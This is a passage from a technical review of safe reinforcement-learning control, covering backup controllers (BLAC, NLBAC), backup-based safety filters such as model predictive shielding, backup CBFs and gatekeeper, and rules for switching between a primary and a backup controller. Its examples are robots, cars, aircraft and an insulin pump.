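The experiments used ten seeds per algorithm, or five for the Quadrotor task. Training lasted 200 episodes in the first three tasks and 1,100 in the Quadrotor task. The two new baselines were MBPPO-Lagrangian, which uses a learned model to enforce a cost budget, and SAC-RCBF, which adds a robust CBF filter to SAC and solves a quadratic program for each action.

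NLBAC also has a version that has no backup controller and learns its own barrier function, called a barrier certificate. The table shows the average reward and safety cost per episode over the last 50 episodes, with large values rounded.

| Algorithm | Unicycle: reward / cost | Car following: reward / cost | PVTOL: reward / cost | Quadrotor: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLBAC with backup | 692.59 / 0.00 | 185.31 / 0.00 | 1,498.47 / 0.66 | not tested |
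| NLBAC with learned barrier, no backup | 663.71 / 0.51 | not tested | 1,498.60 / 0.28 | 259.34 / 0.09 |
| SAC-RCBF | 489.80 / 0.00 | 155.26 / 0.00 | 82.31 / 4.54 | not tested |
| LAC | −261.06 / 53.99 | 38.21 / 137.52 | −403.53 / 259,311 | 109.29 / 1,624 |
| MBPPO-Lagrangian | −198,574 / 6.61 | −0.22 / 295.46 | −27.09 / 6,310 | 90.08 / 1,835 |
| CPO | 221.08 / 4.99 | 1.76 / 63.21 | −1,287 / 921,073 | 239.28 / 207.69 |
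| PPO-Lagrangian | −17,659 / 3.48 | 13.50 / 233.39 | −800.51 / 508,446 | 60.74 / 2,084 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −48,141 / 15.72 | 1.39 / 140.53 | −1,530 / 939,416 | 239.70 / 204.88 |

NLBAC had the highest reward in every task. In the three tasks where Zhao and colleagues used the backup controller, NLBAC's safety cost was zero in two and low but not zero in the third, PVTOL. Some baselines had very large safety costs, which come from runs in which the machine travelled far outside the permitted region, so they are weak evidence of how those algorithms behave near the safety limit.

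SAC-RCBF is the most informative baseline because it also uses CBFs. It matched NLBAC's safety cost of zero in the unicycle and car-following tasks but earned less reward. It also needed an approximate model in advance. Training took 9 hours and 43 minutes in the unicycle task, compared with 2 hours and 3 minutes for NLBAC, and almost 27 hours in the PVTOL task, compared with less than three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the quadratic program may account for the difference.

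NLBAC and SAC-RCBF were also tested under conditions that differed from those in training. A sloped surface slowed the unicycle, wind pushed the aircraft sideways, and in other tests the machines responded up to 40 per cent less or 50 per cent more strongly to part of a command. Both controllers' safety costs stayed at or near zero, but NLBAC's reward in the unicycle task fell noticeably when the response to the speed command changed.

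In one car-following run with the trained system, the fourth car stayed roughly 9 to 10 units behind the third and more than the required 2.5 units from both of its neighbours. Its acceleration stayed between the limits of −3 and 3. The system can therefore keep its target distance and remain safe in that task, but a single run can't show how it handles rarer conflicts.

Another experiment compared the augmented Lagrangian method with dual ascent, which adjusts the multipliers but has no squared penalty. Zhao and colleagues kept all other settings the same and averaged each curve over 15 seeds. For dual ascent, they tried five fixed learning rates in the unicycle task, a linearly decreasing rate for the cars and an exponentially decreasing one for the aircraft. Dual ascent led to many more safety violations. The augmented Lagrangian method eventually earned a high reward and had the fewest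 violations during most of training. This supports the choice of training method but does not test the backup.

### What the backup can take credit for

Neither the BLAC paper nor the NLBAC paper tests its method without the backup. The full methods differ from most baselines in several ways, including CBF constraints at every step, a model of the system and the backup. An improvement over CPO, for example, could come from any of these.

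The results suggest that the CBFs account for most of the safety. SAC-RCBF, which has a filter but no separate backup, reached zero cost in two tasks. NLBAC had a slightly lower cost without a backup than with one in the PVTOL task, and a slightly higher cost in the unicycle task. The two versions of NLBAC also use different barrier functions, so this comparison can't isolate the backup's effect.

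In *Stable and Safe Human-aligned Reinforcement Learning through Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, an earlier workshop version of NLBAC, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of learned backup in the car-following task with ten seeds. Its violations fell to almost zero late in training, but SAC-RCBF, which uses the filter, had none at any point. When a good model is available in advance, a filter that solves for a safe action may therefore protect the machine better during training than a backup that still has to learn.

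In the unicycle task, any benefit from the backup controller should show up in the reward rather than the safety cost, because a trapped robot violates no safety constraint. SAC-RCBF earned about 203 points less than NLBAC, and reaching the destination earns a bonus of 500, so the gap is consistent with a filter that keeps the robot safe but sometimes leaves it stuck. But NLBAC also trains with a CLF constraint, which could explain the gap even if the backup contributed nothing.

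The papers also do not report how often the backup took over, how many trapped robots it freed or how many violations occurred while it was in control. A direct test would start the same trained primary controller behind an obstacle many times, with and without the backup, and count how often the robot reaches its goal. Without such a test, the case for these two backups rests on their design. They provide an action with a clear priority when the primary controller's safety and stability constraints conflict, but how much this improves results is unknown.

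### An insulin controller based on BLAC

BLAC has also been applied outside robotics. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, by Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues (European Control Conference, 2026), uses BLAC's CBF and CLF constraints to train a controller for an insulin pump. During training, the method adjusts random exploratory doses so that they satisfy the CBF conditions to first order. The paper does not mention a backup controller.

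Two safety functions keep the blood glucose level G between 90 and 140 milligrams per decilitre:

h₁ = G − 90 and h₂ = 140 − G.

The Lyapunov function measures the distance from a target of 120. The target is well inside the safe set, so moving toward it does not lead out of the set, unlike in the car-following task.

Baldisseri and colleagues tested the controller on simulated patients who ate meals of varying size at varying times. For one adult over three days, glucose was within the safe set 54.68 per cent of the time. It was above 140 for 45.16 per cent of the time, or about 32 hours, and below 90 for only 0.16 per cent, and it never fell below 70. Under TD3, a standard baseline learning algorithm without safety constraints, glucose was below 70 for 6.41 per cent of the time.

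Across ten virtual adults, the BLAC controller kept glucose in the safe set for an average of 40.1 per cent of the time. Glucose was below 90 for 3.6 per cent of the time, and therefore above the upper limit for more than half of it. TD3 kept glucose in the safe set slightly longer, for 42.7 per cent of the time, but glucose was below 90 for 15.6 per cent. With a rule-based clinical protocol, glucose was in the safe set for 27.5 per cent of the time and below 90 for 12.4 per cent.

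The controller reduced low blood sugar considerably, but it did not make the safe set forward invariant. One likely reason is that h₂ is not a true CBF. Insulin acts slowly, so no dose can stop glucose from rising above 140 soon after a large meal. The pump also can't remove insulin it has delivered, so a dose large enough to bring glucose down quickly may later push it below 90.

This conflict is between two safety constraints, so a backup that ranks safety above stability would not resolve it. The designer would also have to rank the barriers, for example by penalizing slack on the lower limit much more heavily than slack on the upper one. BLAC's backup program allows this, since each safety function has its own penalty weight kᵢ.

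## Backup policies that keep a safe action available

BLAC's and NLBAC's backup controllers are not proven to have a safe action available when they take over. A stricter design lets the learned policy act only while a known backup policy could still bring the system to safety, which keeps the system out of irrecoverable states.

The idea of a backup policy goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could safely try out new control software on a working machine. Simplex has an advanced controller that performs well but may contain errors, and a simple controller whose behaviour engineers have verified. A decision module monitors the state and switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover. The advanced controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify,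 because the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

### The implicit safe set

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three modern methods built on this idea. Each needs a backup policy and a backup set. The backup policy gives an action within the actuators' limits for every state. The backup set is a part of the safe set that the system never leaves while the backup policy is in control. For a car, the policy could be full braking, and the set could be all states in which the car is stationary and clear of the obstacle. A machine that can't stop needs a safe way to keep moving, such as circling at constant height for an aircraft.

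The designer also chooses a horizon T, the time the backup policy has to reach the backup set. The implicit safe set contains every state from which the backup policy keeps the system safe for T seconds and leaves it in the backup set at the end. Usually no formula describes this set, but simulating the backup policy from a state can test whether that state belongs to it.

For the car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, a state with speed v is in the implicit safe set if the free distance ahead is at least the stopping distance, v²/10, and the horizon is at least the stopping time, v/5. With a horizon of 1.5 seconds, every state with a speed above 7.5 metres per second is outside the set, even on an empty road.

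### Why the set always contains a safe action

Suppose the system is in the implicit safe set and the backup policy acts from now on.

1. After T seconds the system is in the backup set, and it stays there, because the backup policy never takes it out.
2. The whole path is therefore safe. Up to time T this follows from the definition of the implicit safe set, and after T it follows because the backup set is part of the safe set.
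3. Now take the state that the system reaches after s seconds on this path. If the backup policy continues for another T seconds, the system remains on the same safe path. It arrives at time T + s, when it is in the backup set. So the state at time s also belongs to the implicit safe set.

The backup policy therefore always provides an action that the actuators can deliver and that keeps the system in the implicit safe set. Van Wijk, Lee and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument in *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*. Their version does not require the function h that describes the safe set to be a CBF, so the designer can use the plain distance to an obstacle as h, even for a heavy car.

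The argument assumes that the model predicts the backup path correctly. A computer also checks the path only at separate instants, and *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) cautions that this may weaken the guarantee.

### Model predictive shielding

Model predictive shielding (MPS), which Osbert Bastani introduced for reinforcement learning, chooses between the learned policy and a backup policy at regular intervals. From the current state, it simulates the learned policy for one interval, followed by the backup policy. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in the backup set, MPS applies the learned policy for that interval. Otherwise it applies the backup policy.

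Suppose the car is driving at 10 metres per second with 12 metres free, and the learned policy commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. After one 0.1-second interval of acceleration, the car would be moving at 10.3 metres per second with 10.99 metres free, and would need 10.61 metres to stop, so MPS accepts the action. After a second interval, it would have 9.94 metres free but need 11.24 to stop, so MPS rejects the action and the car brakes.

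If the car starts in the implicit safe set, it stays safe whether MPS accepts or refuses an action. If MPS accepts the action, the car is still in the set at the end of the interval. If MPS refuses it, the car is already in the set, and braking keeps it there.

MPS can keep rejecting the learned command for a long time. In this example, the car has 0.38 metres more than it needs to stop, and this margin stays the same during full braking. Accelerating for one interval from speed v uses up 0.16v + 0.024 metres of the margin, so MPS won't accept the learned command again until the speed is below about 2.2 metres per second. Braking to that speed takes 1.7 seconds.

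### Backup control barrier functions

A backup CBF produces intermediate actions. It never executes the backup policy itself, and uses it only to work out which actions are admissible. Let φ(τ, x) be the state that the backup policy would reach τ seconds after taking over from x, and let h_b be a function that is at least zero exactly in the backup set. The filter takes the learned policy's proposal k(x) and solves

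minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to

d/dt h(φ(τ, x)) ≥ −α(h(φ(τ, x))) for every τ from 0 to T, and

d/dt h_b(φ(T, x)) ≥ −α_b(h_b(φ(T, x))),

where u must respect the actuator limits. The derivatives measure how the predicted backup path changes as the system moves under the action u. These are ordinary CBF conditions, applied to each point of the predicted path instead of to the current state. Their solution is the admissible action closest to the learned one.

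For the car at 10 metres per second with 12 metres free, the predicted distance to the obstacle is 12 − 10τ + 2.5τ². Under an acceleration a, this distance changes at the rate −10 − aτ. At τ = 2, when the car would have stopped, the distance is 2 metres, so with a gain of 5 the condition is −10 − 2a ≥ −10, or a ≤ 0. Earlier points on the path allow more acceleration. The filter therefore replaces the acceleration of 3 with zero, and the car holds its speed for the moment. As the margin shrinks, the filter makes the car brake.

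*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) explains why this program has a solution everywhere in the implicit safe set, which is because the backup policy's action satisfies all the constraints. But this holds only for suitable functions α and α_b. With a gain of 1, the condition at τ = 1 requires the car to brake at 5.5 metres per second squared or more, which it can't do. The program then has no solution, although the car could stop with 2 metres to spare.

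### gatekeeper

The third method, gatekeeper, uses the same simulation as MPS but doesn't fix when the backup policy takes over. It tries switching times from the longest it considers down to zero, and picks the longest stretch of the learned policy after which it can safely switch to the backup policy. The learned policy acts until this certified stretch ends. The filter can search again at any time to extend the stretch. If it finds no stretch longer than zero, the backup policy acts.

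This makes no difference in the braking example. The car can accelerate for at most 0.12 seconds before it has to brake, so gatekeeper also permits only one interval of 0.1 seconds. The two methods differ when the backup policy would fail now but work later.

Suppose a car may drive over a level crossing but not stop on it. The crossing is 8 metres long, and the learned policy drives at a constant 10 metres per second. When the car is 10.5 metres from the crossing, MPS predicts that after one more interval it would be 9.5 metres away and need 10 metres to stop. It would then stop on the crossing, so MPS brakes. A backup CBF also keeps the car on the near side, because the car would have to leave the implicit safe set to cross. But gatekeeper finds that after 1.9 seconds the car would be past the crossing and could stop there, so it lets the learned policy drive across.

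This requires gatekeeper to search at least 1.85 seconds ahead. With a shorter horizon, it would brake too. Kim and colleagues warn that a short horizon or a coarse set of switching times can make gatekeeper behave almost exactly like MPS.

Driving across the tracks also makes safety depend on the learned policy. For part of the crossing, braking immediately would leave the car on the tracks, so the learned policy has to do what the simulation predicted. A policy like BLAC's, which samples its actions randomly from a distribution, may act differently. A designer could use the policy's average action instead, or fix the random draws before the simulation.

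### How the methods compare

Kim and colleagues rank the methods by how often they accept the primary controller's action, meaning that they leave it unchanged. They prove that gatekeeper accepts the action in every state where MPS does, provided that gatekeeper's search includes the single switching time that MPS tries. Gatekeeper also accepts the action everywhere in the interior of the region where the backup CBF does. At the edge of that region, the backup CBF may accept an action that gatekeeper rejects, because following the primary controller might be unsafe for even a moment.

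In one of the three simulations used to test the methods, a robot with limited acceleration had to pass a round obstacle. The primary controller steered it to a line on one side of the obstacle, and the backup policy steered it to a line on the other. The backup CBF and MPS rejected many starting positions from which the robot could safely have followed the primary controller and switched to the backup later, while gatekeeper accepted a visibly larger region.

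In another test, a robot had to reach a goal along a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy drove the robot into a pocket in the wall. In the remaining test, a car with realistic tyre forces drove along a five-lane road, and the backup policy moved it into an empty lane. The table shows averages over five trials with random starting conditions.

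| Method | Hallway: action unchanged | Hallway: reached goal | Highway: action unchanged | Computing time per step, hallway / highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | no | 60.8% | 10.33 / 27.90 ms |
| MPS | 55.3% | no | 67.5% | 1.31 / 2.64 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% | 10.86 / 3.63 ms |
| gatekeeper, parallel search | 87.5% | yes | 100% | 1.30 / 2.97 ms |

On the highway, all methods reached the goal. The car's own lane was clear, but the backup CBF and MPS made it change lanes because a vehicle in the next lane threatened the escape route. Kim and colleagues identify this as a weakness of the whole approach, because the filter evaluates an action by whether the backup manoeuvre would work, even when the primary controller could have carried on.

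The ranking favours gatekeeper partly because the measure counts a backup CBF that changes an action by one per cent as intervening, just like a shield that replaces the action completely. Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the review, also helped to develop gatekeeper. The tests used conventional primary controllers, so the results don't show how well the filters work with a learned policy's less predictable commands.

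### Safety without arrival

In the hallway, the backup CBF and MPS sent the robot back to the pocket each time the obstacle approached. A robot could do this forever and still meet every condition in the safety proof, because the proof concerns only the safe set and the backup set, and neither depends on the goal.

The backup set may make the goal unreachable. Van Wijk, Lee and colleagues simulated a quadrotor that had to land in a narrow space between two walls. A standard backup CBF kept the quadrotor safe but prevented it from reaching the landing point. Each predicted path had to return to a small backup set within the horizon, so the quadrotor could not move far from that set.

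A designer can reduce this problem by placing the backup set where the task takes the robot. In the hallway test, the backup set included the goal region as well as the pocket. After the obstacle had passed once, gatekeeper could therefore certify a path that ended at the goal, although the safety guarantee didn't require the robot to take that path.

### Finding a backup set and enlarging it

For a backup set and policy to be valid, the set must lie within the safe set, and the policy must respect the actuator limits everywhere and keep the system in the backup set. Gacsi and colleagues regard finding such a pair as the main difficulty. Designers have mostly relied on physical intuition and have not always verified that the system stays in the backup set.

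Their own problem is braking a car whose left and right wheels are on surfaces of different grip, such as when one side is on ice. Full braking on both sides can spin the car, while braking both sides equally makes it stop much later, so they let the car rotate and slip sideways within safe bounds. To find a backup set, they design a controller that would keep the car's sideways motion within an ellipse of states if the actuators had no limits. They then make the ellipse small enough that the controller never reaches those limits inside it. The method needs an operating point where the brakes have force to spare, so the driver's steering angle may change only slowly.

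A set found this way may be much smaller than the safe set, which makes the filter conservative. A longer horizon enlarges the implicit safe set but requires more computation. Several recent papers propose alternatives.

**Separate controllers for reaching the backup set and staying there.** The standard method uses one controller for both tasks, but Van Wijk, Lee and colleagues use a different controller for each. Suppose engineers have verified a gentle controller that brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, which takes 25 metres to stop a car from 10 metres per second. If another controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared until the car has almost stopped and then blends into the gentle one, the car needs only a little over 10 metres. Engineers don't have to verify that the harder controller keeps the car stationary, because it no longer acts once the car is in the backup set.

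In a simulation with limited acceleration and a two-second horizon, an expanding controller with 30 times the backup controller's gain produced a much larger implicit safe set. In the landing task, a fixed expanding controller brought the quadrotor closer to the landing point, but only a version that adjusted the controller's gains during flight reached it. This version changes the gains in the direction that moves the end of the predicted path deepest into the backup set. A poorly chosen expanding controller doesn't endanger the system, but it may add nothing to the backup set.

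Several small backup sets are often easier to verify than one large one. In *SafeSpace*, Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) combine the implicit safe sets of several backup policies in one filter. They simulated a satellite with weak actuators that has to keep its heat shield within a fixed angle of the sun. The satellite could follow a command around the edge of the permitted region with five backup sets, but not with one.

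The combined set is safe in principle, since the satellite can follow whichever backup policy works from its current state. But switching between policies would make the commands jump. To avoid this, Ong and colleagues put the conditions for all the backup sets in one QP, with an extra variable that loosens the conditions of sets the satellite is not in. Where sets overlap, one action has to satisfy the conditions of all of them, and Ong and colleagues assume that such an action exists. Each backup policy satisfies its own conditions, but there may be no action that satisfies them all, so combining sets may reintroduce the kind of conflict that a single backup policy rules out.

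In *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, Uzun and Daş (2026) store regions that the filter has already shown to be safe. The car, travelling at 10 metres per second, can't stop within a 1.5-second prediction horizon. At the end of the horizon, it has been braking throughout but is still moving at 2.5 metres per second, with 2.6 metres free. If the filter has previously certified the states around this one, the prediction can end there, because braking is already known to work from there.

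The stored regions are balls around states on earlier backup paths. The filter checks that the backup policy carries every state in each ball to the next ball, and that the last ball lies within the backup set or an older ball. The backup policy can therefore take several horizons to reach the backup set. In simulations, a quadrotor completed its task safely with a shorter horizon than the standard method needs.

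### Reducing the computation

A backup CBF has to calculate how the whole predicted path would change if the current state changed slightly. For a system with n state variables, it must solve n + n² differential equations at each control step, and then a QP with many constraints. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues point out that small onboard computers may be too slow for this, and that certification rules may exclude software that solves a large QP in flight.

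They restrict the filter to mixtures of two actions,

u = (1 − μ)k_p(x) + μk_b(x),

where k_p is the primary controller, k_b is the backup policy and μ is between 0 and 1. Any mixture respects the actuator limits if both actions do and the permitted actions form a convex set. Each safety constraint becomes a condition aᵢ + bᵢμ ≥ 0 on a single number. The smallest acceptable μ is the largest value of −aᵢ/bᵢ among the constraints with positive bᵢ, or zero if all of these values are negative. No solver is needed, and the number of differential equations drops to 3n.

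For the car with a gain of 5, the mixture is 3 − 8μ, and the filter must keep it at or below zero. It therefore sets μ = 0.375, which gives the same action as the full QP. With several commands, the results may differ. If the primary controller and the backup policy both drive straight ahead, no mixture can swerve, even if swerving would disturb the task least.

The test used a simulated aircraft with eight state variables, flying at 200 metres per second beside a boundary it must not cross. The backup policy banks at 45 degrees and flies a circle with a radius of about 4.1 kilometres. The backup set contains the circles that stay clear of the boundary. The primary controller was set to steer towards a point far beyond the boundary. The mixture and the full QP both kept the aircraft inside, but the mixture used 24 differential equations instead of 72. An earlier method that chose μ by a hand-tuned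 formula also kept the aircraft inside, but made it roll back and forth along the boundary.

### Unknown parameters and uncertain measurements

If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the predicted stop may not happen. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) estimate the unknown parameters while the system runs and keep a proven bound on the error of each estimate. The filter predicts the backup path with the current estimates and adds a margin that covers the greatest possible deviation from that path.

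If the designer knows only that the car can brake at between 4 and 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second in the worst case, so the designer cannot guarantee that it will stop within the available 12 metres. If measurements narrow the range to between 4.9 and 5.1, the car can accelerate for one interval and still stop in time, because it then needs at most 10.83 metres and has 10.99 metres left.

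Daş and colleagues calculate a more cautious margin than the one in this example. Their margin grows along the predicted path and can grow exponentially with the length of the prediction, which is another reason to keep the horizon short. They also require a backup policy that keeps the system in the backup set for every parameter value in the original range, so the estimate can improve only what happens outside that set.

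Measurement errors leave the filter with only an estimate of the state where the backup path starts. The backup policy also acts on this estimate, so its commands may not suit the true state. Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, surround the predicted path of the estimate with an envelope that contains the true path. If the whole envelope is safe, so is the system. They prove that an admissible action always exists if the state estimate's error has a known bound.

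In the braking example, the true speed might be 0.2 metres per second higher than the measured speed, and the true distance 0.5 metres shorter. After one interval of acceleration, the car could then have 10.47 metres free but need 11.03 metres to stop. A filter that allows for this error rejects the action that MPS accepted with perfect measurements. Unlike the margin for uncertainty about the brakes, the margin for measurement error shrinks only if the sensors or the estimator improve.

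### Training under the filter

A designer can put such a filter between the policy and the machine from the first training episode. The policy can then explore freely, though the safety of its random actions depends on the model's accuracy. A learned backup such as NLBAC's can't provide this protection early in training.

However, the filter changes what the policy learns. Suppose the policy commands an acceleration of 3, the filter brakes instead, and the training data pair the policy's command with the outcome of the braking. The critic then learns that accelerating towards an obstacle is harmless. This is true while the filter is present, but the policy would be dangerous without it. If the data pair the braking command with that outcome, the critic learns correctly what braking does but gets no information about the command the policy proposed, so the policy may keep proposing it.

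A small penalty for each intervention encourages the policy to slow down by itself. This can also improve performance. Under MPS, the car had to brake for 1.7 seconds after accelerating for a tenth of a second, and a policy that eased off earlier would keep more of its speed. But if the penalty is too large, the policy may avoid states where the filter intervenes even though the task requires them, as in the hallway.

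Gatekeeper certifies a stretch by simulating the current policy network, so the timing of training updates also matters. If an update changes the network while the car is on the level crossing, the car may no longer follow the certified path. The designer can avoid this by keeping the network fixed until the stretch ends, or by updating it only between episodes.

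## When the backup takes over and when it hands back

A system with two controllers needs a rule for starting the backup and a rule for handing control back. Bad rules can make the system fail even when both controllers are good. For example, the backup may start after a collision has become inevitable, or it may hand back control only for the robot to return to the trap it has just left.

### The rules in BLAC and NLBAC

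In BLAC and NLBAC, the task designer decides when the backup takes over and when it hands back. Each published algorithm has a line that calls the backup under a task-specific condition, which Zhao and colleagues describe in words for each experiment.

In the unicycle task, the backup takes over when the robot is trapped near an obstacle. For NLBAC, Zhao and colleagues add that the robot must have been trapped for some time. The primary controller resumes when the robot is far enough from the trap or when a time limit expires.

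In the car-following task, the backup takes over when the fourth car is too close to the fifth to keep its target distance from the third. It hands back control when the fourth car is no longer near the fifth. NLBAC also sets a time limit here, but BLAC does not.

Both rules respond to symptoms, a stopped robot or a car that is too close, without checking whether the safety and stability constraints conflict. A robot on an open floor could also look trapped if its untrained policy barely moves it.

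### What each trigger detects

The table applies five possible triggers to two earlier examples. In the first, the robot is on the line behind the round obstacle, and a quadratic program with slack on the CLF constraint controls it. In the second, the car is driving at a steady 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, with a CBF gain of 2, and needs 10 metres to stop.

| Trigger | Robot behind the obstacle | Car |
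|---|---|---|
| No action satisfies both constraints | At any distance | 5 metres away, too late to stop |
| The controller gives up 80 per cent of the required progress | 55 centimetres from the edge | Less than 5 metres away, too late to stop |
| The position changes by less than 10 centimetres in 2 seconds | 2 centimetres from the edge | Never before the collision |
| The hazard is within a set distance | At that distance | At that distance |
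| A simulated backup manoeuvre fails | Never | 10 to 11 metres away, just in time |

If the solver finds no action, the constraints conflict, but the conflict may not be urgent. In the robot example, the CLF requires the robot to move towards the goal at a speed of half the remaining distance per second. If the robot can't exceed 3 metres per second, the solver fails whenever the goal is more than 6 metres away, even on an open floor.

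The slack measures the size of the conflict, but it also depends on V. A robot stuck 4 metres from its goal has a slack of 8, while one stuck half a metre away has a slack of 0.125. The table therefore uses the slack divided by V, which is the share of the required progress that the controller gives up. BLAC's primary controller is a network and has no slack, but a designer could calculate its training shortfalls for the current state instead.

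A rule based on lack of movement eventually detects any standstill, but the designer has to choose how long to wait. A robot that arrives 1 millimetre off the line behind the round obstacle frees itself in about 1.5 seconds, so a one-second rule would call the backup needlessly and a two-second rule would not. Either rule would miss a robot that circles endlessly. A rule based on distance to the goal would catch the circling robot, but it could also interrupt a useful detour.

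If the backup takes over at a fixed distance from the hazard, that distance suits only one speed. With a threshold of 15 metres, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has half a second to spare before it must brake. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop, so the backup starts too late. At 2 metres per second it needs only 40 centimetres, so the backup starts far too early.

If the model is accurate, the best warning of a collision is that the backup manoeuvre fails in simulation. But this test can't detect a trap, because a trapped system that stands still is safe. A system that may face both failures therefore needs a second trigger for traps.

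### Acting before a robot stops

Waiting for a robot to stop wastes time, but so does avoiding every possible trap from the start. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, propose a gradual trigger for groups of robots. Each robot calculates a risk R, the average of −ḣ − α(h) over the other robots, plus a constant that keeps R positive. R is high when the robot is approaching others quickly compared with what the CBFs allow. The robot then calculates

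ζ = 1/(1 + e^(−t(R − c))),

where the designer chooses the midpoint c and the steepness t. With c = 1 and t = 10, ζ is 0.007 at R = 0.5 and 0.993 at R = 1.5.

When ζ is close to 0, the robot heads for its goal as usual. As ζ rises, the program puts more weight on a rotated version of the CLF, which makes the robot take a detour. The program also activates a constraint that rules out the conditions for a deadlock.

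In one simulation, four robots started 10 units from the centre of a square, and each had to swap places with the robot opposite. Under an ordinary program with a CLF and CBFs, they stalled near the middle after about 70 time steps. With deadlock avoidance always on, they reached their goals but began their detours early. With the gradual trigger, they drove straight until they were close to each other, and they arrived sooner. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on four real robots, with a fifth as a stationary obstacle.

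R measures how close the robots are and how fast they approach each other, so it can rise even when the robots would have passed without trouble. The added constraint may also leave the program without a solution. In that case, Zhang and colleagues suggest stopping the robot and slowly rotating its CLF.

### Needless takeovers

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, describe existing switching designs as overly conservative and note that these designs can still, in principle, allow violations. They use reinforcement learning to find a switching rule that keeps the system safe while using the experimental controller as much as possible. In simulations with aircraft models, their rule used that controller more than existing methods did.

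Frequent takeovers can also hide a poor primary controller. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy learns both a command and how long to hold it, and a safety override can replace its choice. One pendulum test fixed the holding time, so the policy learned only the command. The override took over on 80.6 per cent of steps, so the system was essentially a conventional linear controller. Checking only whether the pendulum stayed upright would have revealed little about the policy.

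### Rapid alternation

Suppose a primary controller drives a robot towards an obstacle at 1 metre per second, and the backup drives it away at the same speed. The backup acts when the obstacle is less than 50 centimetres away, and the primary controller acts otherwise. With steps of 0.02 seconds, the two controllers can alternate at every step, which is 25 cycles per second. This rapid switching, called chattering, wears out the motors. It also keeps the robot within about 2 centimetres of the threshold, so the switching rule has created a new place for the robot to get stuck.

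Separate thresholds for entry and exit, known as hysteresis, slow the alternation between the controllers. If the backup starts at 50 centimetres and ends at 1 metre, each controller acts for half a second per cycle, so a full cycle takes one second. A minimum dwell time, which keeps the backup in control for at least a set period, has a similar effect. With a minimum of 0.8 seconds, the robot retreats to 1.3 metres and a cycle takes 1.6 seconds. The dwell time also helps when a noisy measurement jumps across both thresholds at once. But neither method ends the cycle, because the primary controller still drives the robot back to the 50-centimetre threshold.

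The minimum dwell time should apply only to the backup. If the primary controller also had to stay in control for at least half a second, the car, moving at 10 metres per second, would travel 5 metres before the backup could intervene.

Chattering can also arise within a single safety filter. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2025), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions*, give the example of a system with position x and velocity v, where the command sets the acceleration. Suppose the safe set is x² + v² ≤ 1 and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. At x = −1 and v = 0, the command has no immediate effect on h, so the filter allows any command. But any acceleration below 0 or above about 1 takes the system out of the safe set by the end of the step. The command then affects h again, and the filter steers the system back. This cycle can repeat many times.

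Brunke and colleagues combine several barrier functions so that the filter stays active, and they calculate how short the time steps must be. In an experiment, their filter kept a real quadrotor inside the safe set, while a filter with one barrier function chattered and failed to keep it there. Hysteresis between two controllers would not help with this chattering, because only one controller is involved.

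### Returning to the same trap

BLAC does not update its networks while the backup acts, so the primary controller resumes unchanged and will probably get stuck again if it starts from a similar position. NLBAC continues to train during a takeover, but its stored data contain nothing about the escape in progress.

Distance from the trap doesn't show whether the robot has escaped. If the robot backs 3 metres straight away from the ellipse's stable trap, to (4, 0), it may satisfy the exit rule, but the primary controller then drives it straight back to the trap. To get around the ellipse, the robot has to pass one of the outer resting points, 2.78 metres to the side.

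A time limit may also end the escape too soon. For example, a search by random sideways steps takes about 43 seconds here, so a 10-second limit would often interrupt it.

If an attempt fails, BLAC's backup may repeat it exactly, because its program returns the same command whenever the state, the model and the learned function L are the same. NLBAC's random actions make a different outcome possible on the next attempt. If each attempt lasts 10 seconds, succeeds one time in five, and follows two seconds of waiting at the trap, the robot needs five attempts on average, or about a minute, to escape.

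A better exit rule would simulate the primary controller from the robot's current position and hand back control only if the simulated path gets past the obstacle. This rule resembles gatekeeper's check but tests for progress as well as safety. If the model is too inaccurate for this, a designer could make each new attempt longer than the last or send the robot the other way.

### When a time limit expires in danger

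A time limit on the backup does little harm in the unicycle task, because a trapped robot is safe. In NLBAC's car-following task, however, the limit can return control to the learned policy while the danger persists.

Suppose the third and fifth cars are 11.5 units apart, and the backup has moved the fourth car to a point 4 units ahead of the fifth. The smallest allowed distance is 2.5 units. If the time limit expires now, the primary controller resumes with a target 9.5 units behind the third car. That target is unsafe because it is only 2 units ahead of the fifth car. If the fourth car approaches the fifth at 1 unit per second, the gap falls below the minimum after 1.5 seconds.

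The backup can prevent this if it takes over again early enough. With a maximum acceleration of 3, it needs a third of a second and 0.17 units to stop the approach, so it must start before the distance falls below 2.67 units.

BLAC avoids this problem because its backup keeps control until the fourth car leaves the dangerous area. But if the fifth car stays close, the backup may never hand back control. A safer compromise is to check whether the danger persists when the time limit expires. If it does, the backup keeps control and the system alerts an operator or tries another manoeuvre.

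### What the primary controller learns from a takeover

Neither BLAC nor NLBAC stores the transitions made by the backup, so the data have a gap at each escape. If a robot waits at a trap for two seconds before the backup starts, and each step lasts 0.02 seconds, the system stores about 100 transitions at the trap and none from the escape. Once the primary controller resumes, the system stores the rest of the route to the goal.

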